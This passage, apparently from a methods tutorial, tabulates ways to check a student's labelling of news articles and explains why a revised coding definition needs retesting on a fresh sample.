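| Revise and relabel | Labels left over from an earlier definition | Rules that fit only these 50 articles |
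| Second reader | Unwritten rules | Assumptions that both readers share |
| Score on fresh articles | Rules that fit only the first 50, and careless labels that led to a bad rule | Mistakes the student makes consistently |

The student's first labels for these 150 articles take two and a half hours, at a minute per article. The fresh articles may reveal another gap in the definition, such as how to label a rally held online. The student should then add a rule and test the new definition on a new sample, because the 85% was measured under the old one.
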